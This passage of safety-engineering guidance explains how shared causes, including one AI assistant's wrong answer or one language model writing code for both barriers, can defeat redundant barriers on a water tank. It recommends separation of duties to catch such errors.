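- **The level sensor.** If it sticks at 3 metres, the AI system chooses the wrong level and the backup never takes over. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would provide a separate measurement.
- **The power supply.** A failed circuit could stop both barriers at once. The equipment should go to a safe state when it loses power.
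- **An assumption.** If engineers used the same estimate of the fastest possible fall in the water level for both barriers, a burst main could defeat both.
- **The AI system itself.** If staff used one language model to write the range check and the backup controller's code, it could put the same mistake in both.

People can also be a shared cause of failure. Suppose one engineer maintains both barriers and asks an AI assistant for the lowest safe water level. The assistant gives 0.5 metres instead of 1, and the engineer enters that number in both the range check and the backup controller. This one wrong answer disables both barriers, but they still pass their tests because the engineer uses the same number to decide what counts as a pass.

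Separation of duties, the NCSC's principle that no person or system should have complete control of a critical function, helps prevent this. The utility could have a second engineer set the backup controller's limit from the tank's original drawings, without consulting the assistant or seeing the first engineer's number. If the two numbers differed, the engineers would have to find out why before either barrier went into service.
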